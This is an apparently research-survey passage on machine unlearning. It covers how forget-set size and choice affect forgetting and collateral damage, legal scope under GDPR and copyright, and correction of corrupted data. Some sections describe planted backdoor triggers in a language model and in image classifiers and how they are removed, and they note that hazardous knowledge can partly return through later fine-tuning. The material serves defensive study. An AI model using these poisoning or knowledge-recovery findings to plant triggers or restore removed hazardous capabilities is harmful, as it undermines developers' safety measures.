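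- Without the W₂ penalty, accuracy on aquarium fish rose to 18.9%, and test accuracy on the other fish rose to 87.0%.

Removing W₂ raises accuracy on aquarium fish, which is an improvement by the retraining standard, although Cheng and colleagues count it as a failure because they want zero accuracy. The retrained network labels 38.4% of aquarium fish as fish, since they look like other fish. The version without W₂ comes closer to that figure than the full method and also does better on the neighbours. Reaching 0% while still recognising the other fish is a strange kind of forgetting, because the network must tell aquarium fish apart well enough to mislabel only them.

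A low target makes more sense in the experiment with text. A classifier had been trained to label all toxic comments about LGBTQ people as normal, and the goal was to undo this. The neighbours were harmless comments about the same group. The method cut the share of toxic comments with the wrong label from 85.1% to 12.0%, close to retraining's 8.6%, and kept 88.9% accuracy on the harmless comments, compared with 93.7% for retraining. SalUn corrected almost as many of the toxic comments, but its accuracy on the harmless ones was only 60.8%.

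The method needs someone to identify the neighbours in advance, though not perfectly. Moving a random 20% of the other fish into the distant group reduced accuracy on their training images only from 98.2% to 93.9%. Choosing neighbours by embedding similarity instead of category gave comparable results.

### Larger forget sets in language models

TOFU, a common test for language models, contains 20 questions about each of 200 invented authors. Forgetting 1%, 5% or 10% of the data means removing two, ten or twenty authors. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) compared the three sizes and concluded that the task gets steadily harder as more authors are removed. Utility in the table combines nine measures of the knowledge the model should keep. The p-value comes from a test of whether the unlearned model's answers differ from those of a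 model trained without the forgotten authors, and a value above 0.1 counts as success.

| Method | Utility at 1% | Utility at 5% | Utility at 10% | p-value at 1% | p-value at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.001 | 2 × 10⁻²¹ |
| Gradient ascent | 0.61 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.014 | 1 × 10⁻²² |
| GradDiff | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.007 | 3 × 10⁻²⁵ |
| NPO | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.79 | 0.03 |
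| FLAT | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| UNLEARN | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.26 |

Gradient ascent ruined the model when the forget set was 5% of the data, and NPO halved the model's utility. But GradDiff did better at 10% than at 5%, and the size of the forget set made almost no difference to FLAT or to UNLEARN, Lizzo and Heck's own method. UNLEARN looks for directions in the weights that belong to the forgotten task, separates them from directions shared with other tasks, and removes only those that aren't shared.

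The loss of utility is stronger evidence than the falling p-values that larger deletions did more harm. Even for the model that had unlearned nothing, the p-value fell from 0.001 to 2 × 10⁻²¹, because a test with 400 questions detects a given difference much more easily than a test with 40. TOFU uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which depends on the largest gap D between two cumulative distributions. With n questions, p is roughly 2e^(−nD²). For gradient ascent, the p-values imply a gap of about 0.35 for both the 1% and 10% deletions. For NPO, the gap shrank from about 0.15 to 0.10, even though the test result changed from success to failure.

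On the TOFU benchmark, unlearning does the most harm to the knowledge most similar to what is being deleted. In *Hierarchical Federated Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025), accuracy on retained invented authors fell from 89.9% after the first pass of unlearning to 66.1% after the fifth. Over the same passes, it fell from 71.2% to 58.4% on real authors and from 81.9% to 79.9% on general facts.

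A test with much smaller forget sets found no such damage. In *RapidUn*, Zhao, Lin and Zhao (2025) taught Llama-3-8B to give absurd science-fiction answers whenever an instruction contained a trigger phrase. They then unlearned this behaviour with 10 to 80 of the poisoned examples and a fixed set of 120 clean ones. Their method, RapidUn, estimates how strongly the examples influence one another and gives less weight to forget examples that strongly influence the clean ones.

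| Forget examples | Trigger still works, gradient ascent | Trigger still works, RapidUn | Clean perplexity, gradient ascent | Clean perplexity, RapidUn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 39% | 24% | 45.3 | 45.0 |
| 20 | 31% | 19% | 45.3 | 44.7 |
| 40 | 25% | 15% | 45.5 | 44.7 |
| 80 | 19% | 13% | 45.5 | 44.7 |

Using more forget examples improved forgetting and barely changed perplexity. The version of gradient ascent in this test also trained on the clean examples, which may partly explain why it did not collapse as it did on TOFU.

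Similarity still affected the results. When Zhao, Lin and Zhao chose the clean examples most similar to the forget set instead of the least similar, perplexity under gradient ascent rose from 45.2 to 48.5, and the trigger worked 34% of the time instead of 24%. RapidUn's perplexity rose only from 44.4 to 45.1.

### Why size mattered in one test and not the other

The content of the extra samples is the most likely reason. Each additional TOFU author adds new facts to remove, whereas the poisoned examples all teach one behaviour, so 80 of them describe the same change more completely than ten do. The absurd answers also have little in common with anything the model should keep, while the invented authors' biographies closely resemble one another.

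The experiments also differed in how they balanced forgetting against protection. Zhao, Lin and Zhao drew three clean examples for every forget example at all four forget-set sizes. If a pass consists of as many draws as there are examples, the number of forgetting steps rose only from about 65 to 100 as the forget set grew from 10 to 80 examples. On TOFU, with a fixed number of passes, forgetting 10% of the data takes ten times as many forgetting steps as forgetting 1%.

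With 40 forget examples, quadrupling the weight on the forget loss raised RapidUn's perplexity from 44.6 to 46.8 and reduced the trigger's success rate only from 15% to 12%. Singh and colleagues likewise report that a higher learning rate or forget weight lowers accuracy on the forgotten facts but often "breaks" the model.

Perplexity can also stay stable when unlearning damages similar samples. In *ZeroUnlearn* (2026), when the number of forgotten facts rose from 10 to 100 on one data set, perplexity stayed at about 13.1, but specificity, a score for related facts that should not change, fell from 20.6 to 14.7. At 1,000 facts, perplexity was still only 14.3, while specificity was 12.2. On a second data set, specificity barely changed between 10 and 100 facts. Zhao, Lin and Zhao measured perplexity on clean instructions in general, so they could have missed a loss on the ones most similar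 to the forget set.

Finally, the tests cover different numbers of forget examples. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* reports that utility stays fairly stable between 50 and 100 examples and declines more clearly beyond that, so a test that stops at 80 might end before the damage begins.

No experiment has varied these factors one at a time. If content matters most, adding near-copies of a target to a forget set should produce results like those of the trigger experiment, because the copies mostly repeat the same information, while adding ordinary neighbours should produce results like those of TOFU. Size alone cannot explain the damage, because in *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026), two forget sets of 236 examples each harmed nearby knowledge to different degrees, depending on which facts they contained.

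## Does it matter more which samples are removed than how many?

Whether the choice of samples matters more than their number depends on how the samples support the information being removed. If a fact can be inferred only from two others together, removing either one prevents the inference, while removing a hundred unrelated facts does not. But if a forget set consists mostly of similar samples, removing a small random subset can have nearly the same effect as removing them all.

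### Facts that follow from other facts

A near-copy reveals its target on its own. Several facts can also reveal a target jointly, even if none of them resembles it. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that has forgotten that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. If the model still knows that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross and that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross, anyone can work out the forgotten fact with the rule

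(X, husband, Z) and (Y, father, Z) → (X, child, Y).

Let K be the facts the model knew, U the facts it lost and R a list of such rules. The deductive closure, Ω(K − U, R), contains the remaining facts and everything that follows from them under R. A method deeply unlearns a fact k if k is not in Ω(K − U, R). A deep unlearning set is minimal if leaving any fact out of it would make k deducible again. There are often several minimal sets. In the example, the target and Camila's marriage form one, and the target and Wyatt's father form another.

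Wu and colleagues score a method on recall and accuracy. Recall is the share of a minimal set that the method removed, measured on the minimal set it came closest to removing in full. Accuracy is the share of all other facts that the model still knows. Any true recall below 1, even 0.8, means that the target can still be deduced from the facts that remain. If the removed facts blocked every deduction, they would include a complete minimal set, and recall would be 1.

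Wu and colleagues invented 100 people, with 400 facts about family relationships and 300 about birthplaces, birth years and jobs. They trained four language models on these facts, then used four methods to unlearn 55 of the family facts, one at a time. No method reached 0.8 on both recall and the share of other facts kept. The best result came from gradient ascent on Llama2-7b, which kept an average of 77% of the other facts when recall was at least 0.8. The model therefore lost about 160 other facts when one family relationship was hidden this way. Unlearning also damaged family facts more than biographical ones.

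The methods trained only on the target, so they could remove the supporting facts only if forgetting spread to them. They also had no retained facts to limit the damage. Two of the ten printed rules for "child" are wrong, because they count a person's son-in-law or daughter-in-law as their child. If the experiments used these rules as printed, then to get full recall, a method sometimes had to remove facts that do not support the target.

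### Hints instead of rules

Because most real knowledge does not follow strict rules, *Do LLMs Really Forget?* tests whether the facts remaining in the model make the target likely. The test looks for chains of up to three facts that lead from the target's subject to its object. It takes candidate facts from YAGO3-10, a collection of more than a million facts based largely on Wikipedia, and keeps those that the unlearned model confirms with enough confidence. Another language model then rates how strongly these facts support the target, from 0 to 5. The score is the relative fall in this rating after unlearning, so a fall from 4 to 1 gives 0.75.

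In one case, a model no longer gave a confident answer about whether the firm B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. But it still retained the facts that the firm is known for Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owns Brookfield Place. These facts do not prove that the firm designed the building, but they make it a good guess, which can be enough to expose private information.

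Across 200 targets, most settings scored at least 20% lower when the judge considered supporting facts than when it considered only the target. For NegGrad+ on a Qwen model, the score fell from 0.70 to 0.53. In another setting, on a Llama model, its score fell only from 0.96 to 0.90, but the supporting facts had been lost through general damage to the model, which also changed more than 80% of its answers about neighbouring facts.

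### Cutting every path

*Making LLMs Truly Forget* proposes a method, DUMIC, that selects supporting facts to unlearn along with the target. One of its examples is that Ron and Ginny Weasley, characters in the Harry Potter novels, are siblings. The method has three stages:

1. Search: Starting from Ron, DUMIC asks the model for related facts and collects the people and things it mentions. It also decodes the model's internal layers to find names missing from the answer. It checks which of these the model can connect to Ron, then continues from each of them until it reaches Ginny or the limit on path length.
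2. Prune: Another language model discards chains that do not support the target. DUMIC also drops paths containing facts that the original model does not know confidently.
3. Cut: Each remaining fact has a cost equal to the model's confidence in it. An algorithm finds the cheapest set of facts that breaks every path, and DUMIC adds the target to this set.

Suppose the search finds two paths, one through the father, Arthur, and one through the mother, Molly. Each path needs both of its facts, because we can't infer anything about Ginny from knowing only that Arthur is Ron's father. The confidences are invented: 0.95 that Arthur is Ron's father, 0.80 that he is Ginny's father, 0.90 that Molly is Ron's mother, and 0.85 that she is Ginny's mother.

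| Supporting facts removed | Cost | Can the model still connect Ron and Ginny? |
|---|---|---|
| Arthur as father of both | 1.75 | Yes, through Molly |
| Both of Ron's parents | 1.85 | No |
| Both of Ginny's parents | 1.65 | No |
| All four facts | 3.50 | No |

The first three rows each remove two facts, but only two of these rows hide the sibling relation. DUMIC would choose the third row, so the model could still name Ron's parents but not Ginny's.

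There is no such choice with near-copies. Each one is a path with only one link, so every copy has to be removed, as in Xu and colleagues' experiments with reconstructed images.

The model's confidence in a fact is a rough guide to what the model loses when that fact is deleted. Its confidence that Arthur is Ginny's father, for example, does not measure how many people will ask about this fact or how many other answers depend on it. D'Angelo and colleagues' integer program instead estimates how each deletion affects examples the owner wants to protect.

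The cut also covers only the paths that the search finds. If the search misses Fred, the brother of Ron and Ginny, the model can still connect the two through him. Decoding the internal layers of the language model Gemma4-31B raised the number of usable paths found for 100 targets from 828 to 1,376, and the share of targets with at least one path from 76% to 93%. But a separate search of facts extracted from the novels found 2,794 usable paths, about twice as many.

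### Target only, all supporting facts or the cut

The researchers compared three forget sets for the 100 Harry Potter facts with the most supporting paths. On Qwen3.5-27B, the forget set had 100 examples with the targets alone, 616 with all the supporting facts found, and 236 with the minimum cut.

They measured forgetting on the supporting paths, taking the confidence of a path to be that of its least certain fact. If the unlearned model gets any fact on a path wrong, or has zero confidence in it, the path scores 1. Otherwise it scores

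1 − (path confidence after unlearning)/(path confidence before).

The path through Arthur has an original confidence of 0.80, the lower of 0.95 and 0.80. If the confidence falls to 0.60 and the model still answers both questions correctly, the path scores 0.25. The forgetting score is calculated by averaging the path scores for each target, then averaging those results across all targets.

Local utility is the share of neighbouring facts on which the model gives the same answer as before unlearning. For each target, the researchers sampled 30 facts within three links of the two people or things it connects, excluding the target and its supporting facts. Each cell below gives the forgetting score, then local utility.

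| Model and method | Targets only | All supporting facts | Minimum cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, gradient ascent | 0.799 / 0.885 | 0.963 / 0.707 | 0.926 / 0.745 |
| Qwen, NPO with retained facts | 0.555 / 0.948 | 0.947 / 0.613 | 0.883 / 0.891 |
| Gemma, gradient ascent | 0.552 / 0.888 | 1.000 / 0.000 | 0.690 / 0.905 |
| Gemma, NPO with retained facts | 0.387 / 0.926 | 0.999 / 0.196 | 0.583 / 0.844 |

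Removing the minimum cut gave a higher forgetting score than removing the targets alone for all five methods on both models. Removing all the supporting facts usually scored higher still but damaged the model more. With gradient ascent on Gemma, it produced a perfect forgetting score by destroying the model, which also scored zero on a reasoning test.

Both measures favour the larger forget sets. The forgetting score covers only supporting facts, which DUMIC trains the model to forget, so a higher score is partly a result of how forgetting is measured. Local utility excludes each target's supporting facts, so forgetting that Arthur is Ginny's father does not count as damage for this target, though Harry Potter readers would probably consider it a loss.

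The amount of training also differed between the settings. The researchers chose the number of passes by checking utility. On Gemma, they ran gradient ascent for two passes on the targets alone but only one pass on each larger set. On Qwen, every setting had five passes, so training on a forget set of 616 examples involved about six times as many example presentations as training on one of 100.

### The same number of examples

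To separate the choice of facts from the number of examples, the researchers expanded the target-only forget set on Qwen to 236 examples as well. They then trained both versions for five passes. The first column below repeats the forgetting score with the original 100 examples for comparison.

| Method | Forgetting, 100 targets | Forgetting, targets only, 236 examples | Forgetting, minimum cut, 236 examples | Local utility, targets only, 236 examples | Local utility, minimum cut, 236 examples |
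|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.799 | 0.871 | 0.926 | 0.857 | 0.745 |
| GradDiff | 0.839 | 0.871 | 0.936 | 0.863 | 0.781 |
| NPO | 0.794 | 0.893 | 0.926 | 0.870 | 0.777 |
| NPO with retained facts | 0.555 | 0.716 | 0.883 | 0.924 | 0.891 |
| SimNPO | 0.806 | 0.869 | 0.905 | 0.817 | 0.780 |

When the number of samples removed was held equal, choosing supporting facts raised the forgetting score by 0.033 to 0.167 but lowered local utility every time, by 0.033 to 0.112. The best trade-off came from NPO with retained facts, where forgetting rose from 0.716 to 0.883 and local utility fell from 0.924 to 0.891. With ordinary NPO, forgetting rose by only 0.033 while local utility fell by 0.093.

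The number of examples mattered too. Expanding the target-only set from 100 to 236 examples produced between a third and three quarters of the total improvement in forgetting, depending on the method. For three of the five methods, this expansion contributed more than the choice of supporting facts.

It is unclear from the description of the control whether the 136 extra examples were rewordings of the original targets or something else. The control also does not test the minimum cut itself, which would require a comparison with 136 randomly chosen supporting facts. The experiment therefore provides evidence for including some supporting facts, but it does not establish that the minimum cut is the best selection.

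### Leaving out the unusual samples

DUMIC adds samples to a forget set, but other researchers get good results by taking samples out. *UPCORE* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) found that unlearning damaged the model more when the forget set was more spread out in the model's internal representation. It therefore removed the 10% of samples furthest from the rest and unlearned only the others.

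They found these outliers with an isolation forest, an algorithm that repeatedly splits the data at random values and counts how many splits it takes to separate each sample from the others. Unusual samples take fewer splits to separate than samples in crowded regions.

They tested this with Llama-3.1-8B on six topics from a set of facts with one-word answers. The table shows the results after ten passes of gradient ascent. The first three columns are ROUGE scores, which here are close to the share of questions the model answers correctly. Utility combines the probabilities the model gives to correct answers.

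| Forget set | Facts to forget | Retained facts | Neighbouring facts | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.997 | 0.546 | 0.820 | 0.433 |
| Whole set | 0.018 | 0.381 | 0.144 | 0.182 |
| Random 90% | 0.011 | 0.411 | 0.104 | 0.211 |
| 90% without outliers | 0.017 | 0.430 | 0.190 | 0.350 |

Which samples were left out mattered more than how many. Leaving out a random 10% raised utility by 0.03, while leaving out the outliers raised it by 0.17 with almost the same forgetting. But the neighbouring facts were mostly lost in both cases. The advantage of leaving out the outliers was also smaller when Patil and colleagues measured the whole trade-off between forgetting and utility during training. The whole set scored 0.343, the random selection 0.353 and UPCORE, which leaves out the outliers, 0.387.

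Removing the first 10% of samples gave the largest gain, and removing more did not help further. Performance dipped at 20% and stayed fairly stable beyond 30%.

The model also forgot most of the facts that UPCORE had left out. Its score on those facts fell from 1.00 to 0.053 with gradient ascent, to 0.127 when the model learned to refuse, and to 0.231 with NPO. That may be enough if the goal is to weaken a whole topic. But if each fact is a separate person's deletion request, NPO failed to fulfill nearly a quarter of the excluded requests.

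### When five percent is enough

Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, cut forget sets much further. A coreset is a small part of a data set that can stand in for the whole. The researchers used WMDP, a benchmark for removing hazardous knowledge about biology and cybersecurity. Its questions each have four possible answers, so a model that has forgotten everything should get about 75% of them wrong.

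Unlearning the whole forget set with RMU, a method that pushes the model's internal representations of the forgotten texts towards random values, raised the share of wrong answers about biology from 35.4% to 69.5%. Unlearning a random 5% of the set raised it to 72.0%. Across the two methods and two subjects tested, the random 5% never fell more than 1.6 points short of the whole set. The model also kept about as much general knowledge as it did after unlearning the whole set, or slightly more.

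The choice of samples hardly mattered either. The researchers tried selecting texts by gradient size, by position in the model's internal representation, and by how strongly the model had memorized them. The gains over random selection were usually small enough to be due to chance.

However, RMU needed more than 70 passes over 1% of the WMDP texts to work as well as it normally does with one pass over all of them. Seventy passes over 1% of the texts present about 70% as many examples as one full pass, so the amount of training fell much less than the variety of texts. A smaller forget set saves the work of collecting texts but may save little computation.

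Pal and colleagues suggest that a few important words produce much of the unlearning. They used a language model to pick out words related to the hazardous subject, then trained on lists of only those words. After 300 passes, this produced most of the effect of the original texts. In their examples, the unlearned models responded to passages about bacteria or vaccines with nonsense. A model can learn to respond this way to certain words without losing each fact separately.

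Pal and colleagues suspect that the effect comes from repetition among the texts and would be much weaker if the texts were independent. They also found a possible weakness of small forget sets. Training on unrelated mathematics problems restored some of the biological knowledge, and did so faster in models that had unlearned with fewer texts. Resistance to prompts designed to extract the knowledge was about the same for small and large forget sets.

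Retraining from scratch without the same 5% of the articles would achieve little, since the other 95% would stay in the training data. The small forget set is enough only because approximate unlearning also affects what the model learned from texts outside that set.

### Images near the edge of a class

Another reason to leave samples out, for image classifiers, is that retraining would hardly change the predictions for many of them. In *PeriUn*, Yoo, Han and colleagues compared networks before and after retraining without 3,000 randomly chosen images. Most of the images that the retrained networks got wrong were ones the original networks had been least confident about. These images tend to lie near the boundary between two classes.

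PeriUn therefore ranks the samples in the forget set by the original network's confidence and gives only the share with the lowest confidence to an existing unlearning method. The table shows results when that method is SalUn. The scores use the same comparison with retraining as Zhao and colleagues, and 100 means the same average accuracy as the retrained model on the forget, retain and test sets.

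| Data and network | Retrained network's errors on the forget set | 10% unlearned | 30% | 50% | 70% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 7.5% | 97.9 | 97.6 | 97.1 | 97.0 | 96.8 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 84.1 | 97.8 | 97.1 | 94.1 | 94.6 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 35.8% | 80.6 | 89.1 | 97.6 | 96.4 | 89.4 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, VGG-16 | 40.1% | 76.6 | 89.0 | 96.1 | 89.2 | 74.0 |

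In every row, the best result came from the smallest share of images that exceeded the retrained network's error rate. This suggests that the number of images unlearned explains much of the result. SalUn teaches the network wrong labels, so unlearning 30% of the forget set makes the network misclassify roughly 30% of it, which is close to the share a retrained network misclassifies on CIFAR-100. Unlearning a random 30% might match the retrained network's average accuracy nearly as well. The main results do not include that comparison, and the score does not measure whether the two networks misclassify the same images.

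Other evidence supports choosing uncertain images. Yoo and colleagues compared the images that each method made the network misclassify, focusing on those the network had originally been most confident about. SalUn on the whole forget set changed the predictions for the most confident images, while PeriUn and retraining did not. PeriUn also brought the results of a membership inference attack closer to those for retraining in all four settings.

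With gradient ascent, PeriUn changed the score by less than 0.2 points, probably because ascent had barely unlearned anything. Even when ascent used the whole forget set, the networks still classified more than 97% of it correctly. The researchers suggest instead that ascent disrupts all the network's features, which makes the selection less useful.

PeriUn also tends to skip an image whose copy remains in the training data, because the network is probably confident about both. PeriUn therefore does not help meet the recovery standard.

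### When forgetting spreads

The studies with small forget sets rely on forgetting to spread to samples they leave out, but the studies of inference found that it often fails to reach supporting facts. Both can happen because unlearning one sample affects others with similar gradients. Those can be omitted targets or samples the model should keep, so the same process also causes collateral damage. A method that spreads widely therefore needs fewer forget samples but does more damage. In the UPCORE experiment, gradient ascent removed most of the omitted facts and also most of the neighbouring ones.

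In *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models*, Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2024) measured how far forgetting spreads to new questions on 21 tasks. They trained Llama 2 to do a task well, then trained it on random answers to the same questions. On some tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, the model also gave random answers to new questions. On others, such as science questions, it gave random answers to the training questions but still answered very similar new ones correctly.

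The results were similar with 100 and 1,000 training examples. Harder tasks were not consistently harder to forget. Forgetting spread more when the model had been less confident in the right answers and when its internal representations of the questions varied less, though both relationships were weak. They held for whole tasks but did not predict which individual questions the model would forget.

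The finding about representations fits with UPCORE. When samples lie close together, unlearning some of them tends to affect the others, but when they are widely scattered, unlearning may miss some of them and still harm samples outside the group. For example, Zhang and colleagues found that random answers to science questions left other science questions mostly intact but disrupted the sentence task.

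The way a model trains can matter as much as the forget set. In the DUMIC experiments, GradDiff with only the 100 targets scored 0.839 on the supporting paths when it could change all of Qwen's weights. With LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights, it scored −0.643, meaning the model had on balance become more confident about the supporting facts. The two runs used the same targets but different learning rates. With LoRA, adding the facts from the minimum cut raised the score to 0.548, a much larger improvement than when all the weights could change. Adding supporting facts to the forget set therefore helps more when training on the targets alone does not make the model forget those facts.

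The choice of retained samples also affects how far the damage spreads. Peleg and colleagues unlearned the Challenger disaster with GradDiff, then asked unrelated questions with the same form as the forget questions, such as how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 metres. With an earlier training set, accuracy on these questions fell from 36% to 6%. Their new training set includes retained questions that share the form or vocabulary of the forget questions. Average accuracy on all retained questions was 51.1% before unlearning, 23.8% after unlearning with the earlier set, and 45.2% with the new one. The new set also reduced the share of Challenger facts that the model still revealed, from 16% with the earlier set to 4%.

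## When should similar samples be deleted, and when kept?

Which similar samples should be deleted depends on why the data is being removed. For personal data, the relevant samples are those about the same person. For copyright, they are copies of the same work; for corrupted data, samples with the same fault; and for dangerous knowledge, all texts on the topic. Pixel distance and embedding similarity match these relationships only loosely, so a similarity search can find candidates but is not enough to decide which ones to delete.

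### Personal data

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation, whose formal title begins *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), gives a person the right to have "personal data concerning him or her" erased. The right applies on any of six grounds, such as when the person withdraws consent and the company has no other legal basis, or when the company processed the data unlawfully. Exceptions include freedom of expression and some scientific research.

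Personal data is information relating to an identified or identifiable person, and the article does not mention similarity. An erasure request can therefore cover records about the requester but not records about other people, however similar they are. The table shows how this applies to p, the photograph of the woman at the market stall, assuming that she is identifiable in the pictures that show her, that one of the six grounds applies and that no exception does.

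| Photograph | Similarity to p | Can she have it erased? |
|---|---|---|
| Cropped copy p′ | Nearly identical | Yes |
| Another visitor's picture of her at the stall | High | Yes |
| Her graduation portrait | Low | Yes |
| A stranger who looks like her, at another stall | High | No |
| Her stall at night, without her | Moderate | Only if it identifies her, for example through a name on the sign |

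A search for images similar to p would probably make two errors, missing the portrait and returning the stranger's picture. The other visitor's picture does not derive from p, but it is still personal data about her. Group pictures are harder to decide on because they are also personal data about the other people in them. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* asks whether a deletion should include family photographs, or pictures with the person in the background, and finds no obvious boundary.

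It is less settled whether a company that erases the records must also change a model trained on them. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, partly addresses this in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). It considers that a model's parameters can "absorb" personal data, and that authorities must judge case by case whether a model is anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance that someone using any means reasonably likely to be used could extract personal data about the people in its training set or obtain it through queries. This test resembles the recovery standard with a realistic attacker, and a model retrained without p but with p′ could fail it.

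The EDPB lists unlearning among the extra safeguards a company can offer, for instance to people who report that a model has memorized their data. If a company trained a model on unlawfully processed data, authorities can order it to erase that part of the data set. Where this is impossible, they can order it to erase the whole data set or the model, provided that the order is proportionate. The law can therefore require a very large deletion because the company broke the rules, but not because the records are similar.

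Records of similar people can still reveal something about the requester. Suppose a model has learned from many other patients how age, address and occupation relate to an illness. A user who types in the requester's details may get a correct guess about her health, even though the company deleted everything about her. Deleting the other patients' records would remove data they may have agreed to share. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* suggests that blocking such answers may be more appropriate. It also notes that California's privacy regulators treat inferred facts as personal information when a company uses them to build a profile.

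The technical evidence supports the same conclusion as the law. Xu and colleagues found that after they unlearned a target image, their reconstructions of its altered copies barely changed, so the copies need deleting too. Carlini and colleagues' results suggest caution about deleting lookalikes, because removing some people's pictures can make the remaining ones easier to identify as training data.

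### Copyrighted works

United States copyright protects the expression in a particular work, not the ideas or facts in it. A painter can object to copies of her painting but cannot claim every picture in a similar style. Deleting her painting should therefore include removing scans, crops and recoloured versions of it, while leaving other artists' work in the data. Some of the copies may not have to be deleted, because the fair use defence can cover some copying, potentially including copying for training.

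No similarity threshold can automatically separate the samples that should be deleted from those that should be kept. In copyright cases, courts ask whether two works are "substantially similar" in their expression, and *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* stresses that this judgment is subjective and does not reduce to a formula. A pencil sketch of a protected character may infringe even if its pixels have little in common with the original, and an unrelated landscape that uses a painter's usual colours may be lawful despite being close to that painter's work in embedding space.

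The paper's main example is CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training set contains no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but it contains people's own photographs of the character, such as snapshots from Disney World. When prompted with "Mickey Mouse", the model generated a picture that a court could find substantially similar to the character, so excluding the unlicensed images was not enough to prevent a resemblance. Removing the snapshots as well would delete lawful pictures, and reliably preventing any resemblance might require the model to unlearn other cartoon mice.

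Similar samples also make it harder to tell what caused an infringing output. A company might retrain its model without the painter's work, show that the new model still generates much the same picture, and argue that her painting was not the cause. This proves little if copies or derivative works stayed in the data, for the same reason that p has a memorization score near zero while p′ remains. If the new model no longer generates the picture, that is not conclusive either, because two models trained on identical data can respond differently to the same prompt.

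Liu and colleagues found that a text filter strict enough to catch altered copies also discards a lot of unrelated writing. A publisher who wants one novel removed would do better to look for long shared passages than for every short overlap.

### Corrupted data

The case for expanding the forget set to include similar samples is strongest when the data is corrupted. Nobody has a right to keep a poisoned image in the training data, and the developer usually wants to correct the model's behaviour, whichever samples caused it. But developers seldom find all the bad samples.

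In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) set out this problem and tested it on image classifiers. In one experiment, they poisoned 500 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. They turned 0.3% of each poisoned image's pixels white, in the bottom right corner, and changed its label to class zero, so the network learned to output that class for images with this mark. They then gave each unlearning method between 10% and 100% of the poisoned images and measured how often the network labelled marked test images correctly.

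Retraining brought no improvement until the researchers had identified at least 80% of the poisoned images. At 80%, 100 of them are still in the data, which is enough for the network to learn the trigger again. A retrained model is therefore the wrong reference here unless the forget set is complete, because the poisoned images that weren't identified still poison it.

Bad samples left in the data matter less when they have little in common, according to *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues, 2025). A network can learn a rule from a few images with the same trigger and apply it to every image with that trigger. Random labelling mistakes follow no rule, so the network has to memorize each one separately, and a mistake that stays in the data does little harm beyond its own image. If a fifth of the bad samples are missed, about a fifth of the damage might remain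 when they are random mistakes, and nearly all of it when they share a trigger.

Ordinary similarity measures are bad at finding poisoned samples. The trigger covers about three of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image, so a poisoned ship and a poisoned frog share little besides those pixels and a wrong label. A search by pixel distance would return clean ships for the poisoned ship and clean frogs for the poisoned frog. Goel and colleagues note that learning to detect the remaining bad samples from a small identified set may be impossible when the manipulation is subtle and the data has many dimensions.

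Some methods try to remove the fault without finding every sample. The table compares their results on triggers with those of retraining.

| Share of poisoned samples identified | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | CUTS | Nearly eliminates the attack |
| 10% | SSD | Restores correct labels, but lowers accuracy on other images |
| 50% | REM | Cuts the trigger's success from 99% to about 10%, the level of chance |
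| Less than 80% | Retraining | No improvement |
| 100% | Retraining | Best result |

SSD shrinks the weights that matter much more to the identified samples than to the rest. This works for a trigger because a few weights encode it. But SSD lowered accuracy on unaffected CIFAR-10 images by an average of 8.9 percentage points, and it failed completely when Goel and colleagues swapped the labels of half the cats and half the dogs, a fault that was spread over many weights. Retraining did better on the swapped labels, improving steadily as a larger share of them was identified.

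REM is designed for retained data that still contains bad samples, and is meant to control where the network stores the fault they cause. It adds new neurons to the trained network and uses NPO to weaken the fault in the original ones. It then trains the enlarged network on all the data, sending every identified bad sample through the same group of new neurons. That group becomes the easiest place to store the fault, including the part that comes from unidentified samples. REM then discards the new neurons.

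Schoepf and colleagues averaged results over three kinds of corruption and ten identified shares, from 10% to 100%. After REM, a network correctly labeled 81.2% of the corrupted images, compared with 53.6% after retraining and 35.3% with no unlearning. Accuracy on clean test images was about 90.5% after both REM and retraining.

CUTS needs no bad training samples at all, only knowledge of the kind of fault. Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025), in *Subtract the Corruption*, put the suspected trigger on a small set of stand-in images and briefly trained the model on them, which made the fault worse. They then moved the weights in the opposite direction:

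θ_new = θ − α(θ_worse − θ).

For triggers, they chose the smallest α at which the attack worked on no more than 1% of the stand-in images. They also report that CUTS recovers much of the accuracy lost to wrong labels. But someone must first recognise what kind of corruption the model has.

*Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) says existing methods still degrade rapidly when developers have identified less than 80% of the bad samples. REM and CUTS are exceptions for simple triggers, but the same paper cites evidence that existing methods fail against adversarial corruption and large-scale poisoning.

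### Bad labels on useful images

Removing bad samples usually improves a model, even when the deletion is large. Santana and Cordeiro (2026), in *Forget or Fine-tune?*, tested this on Food-101N, a set of 310,009 food pictures, about a fifth of them mislabelled. A network retrained without the identified errors was clearly more accurate than the original. Relabelling, an approximate method, came within 1.1 percentage points of the retrained network's accuracy in about a tenth of the time. However, Santana and Cordeiro ran each method only once on this data set.

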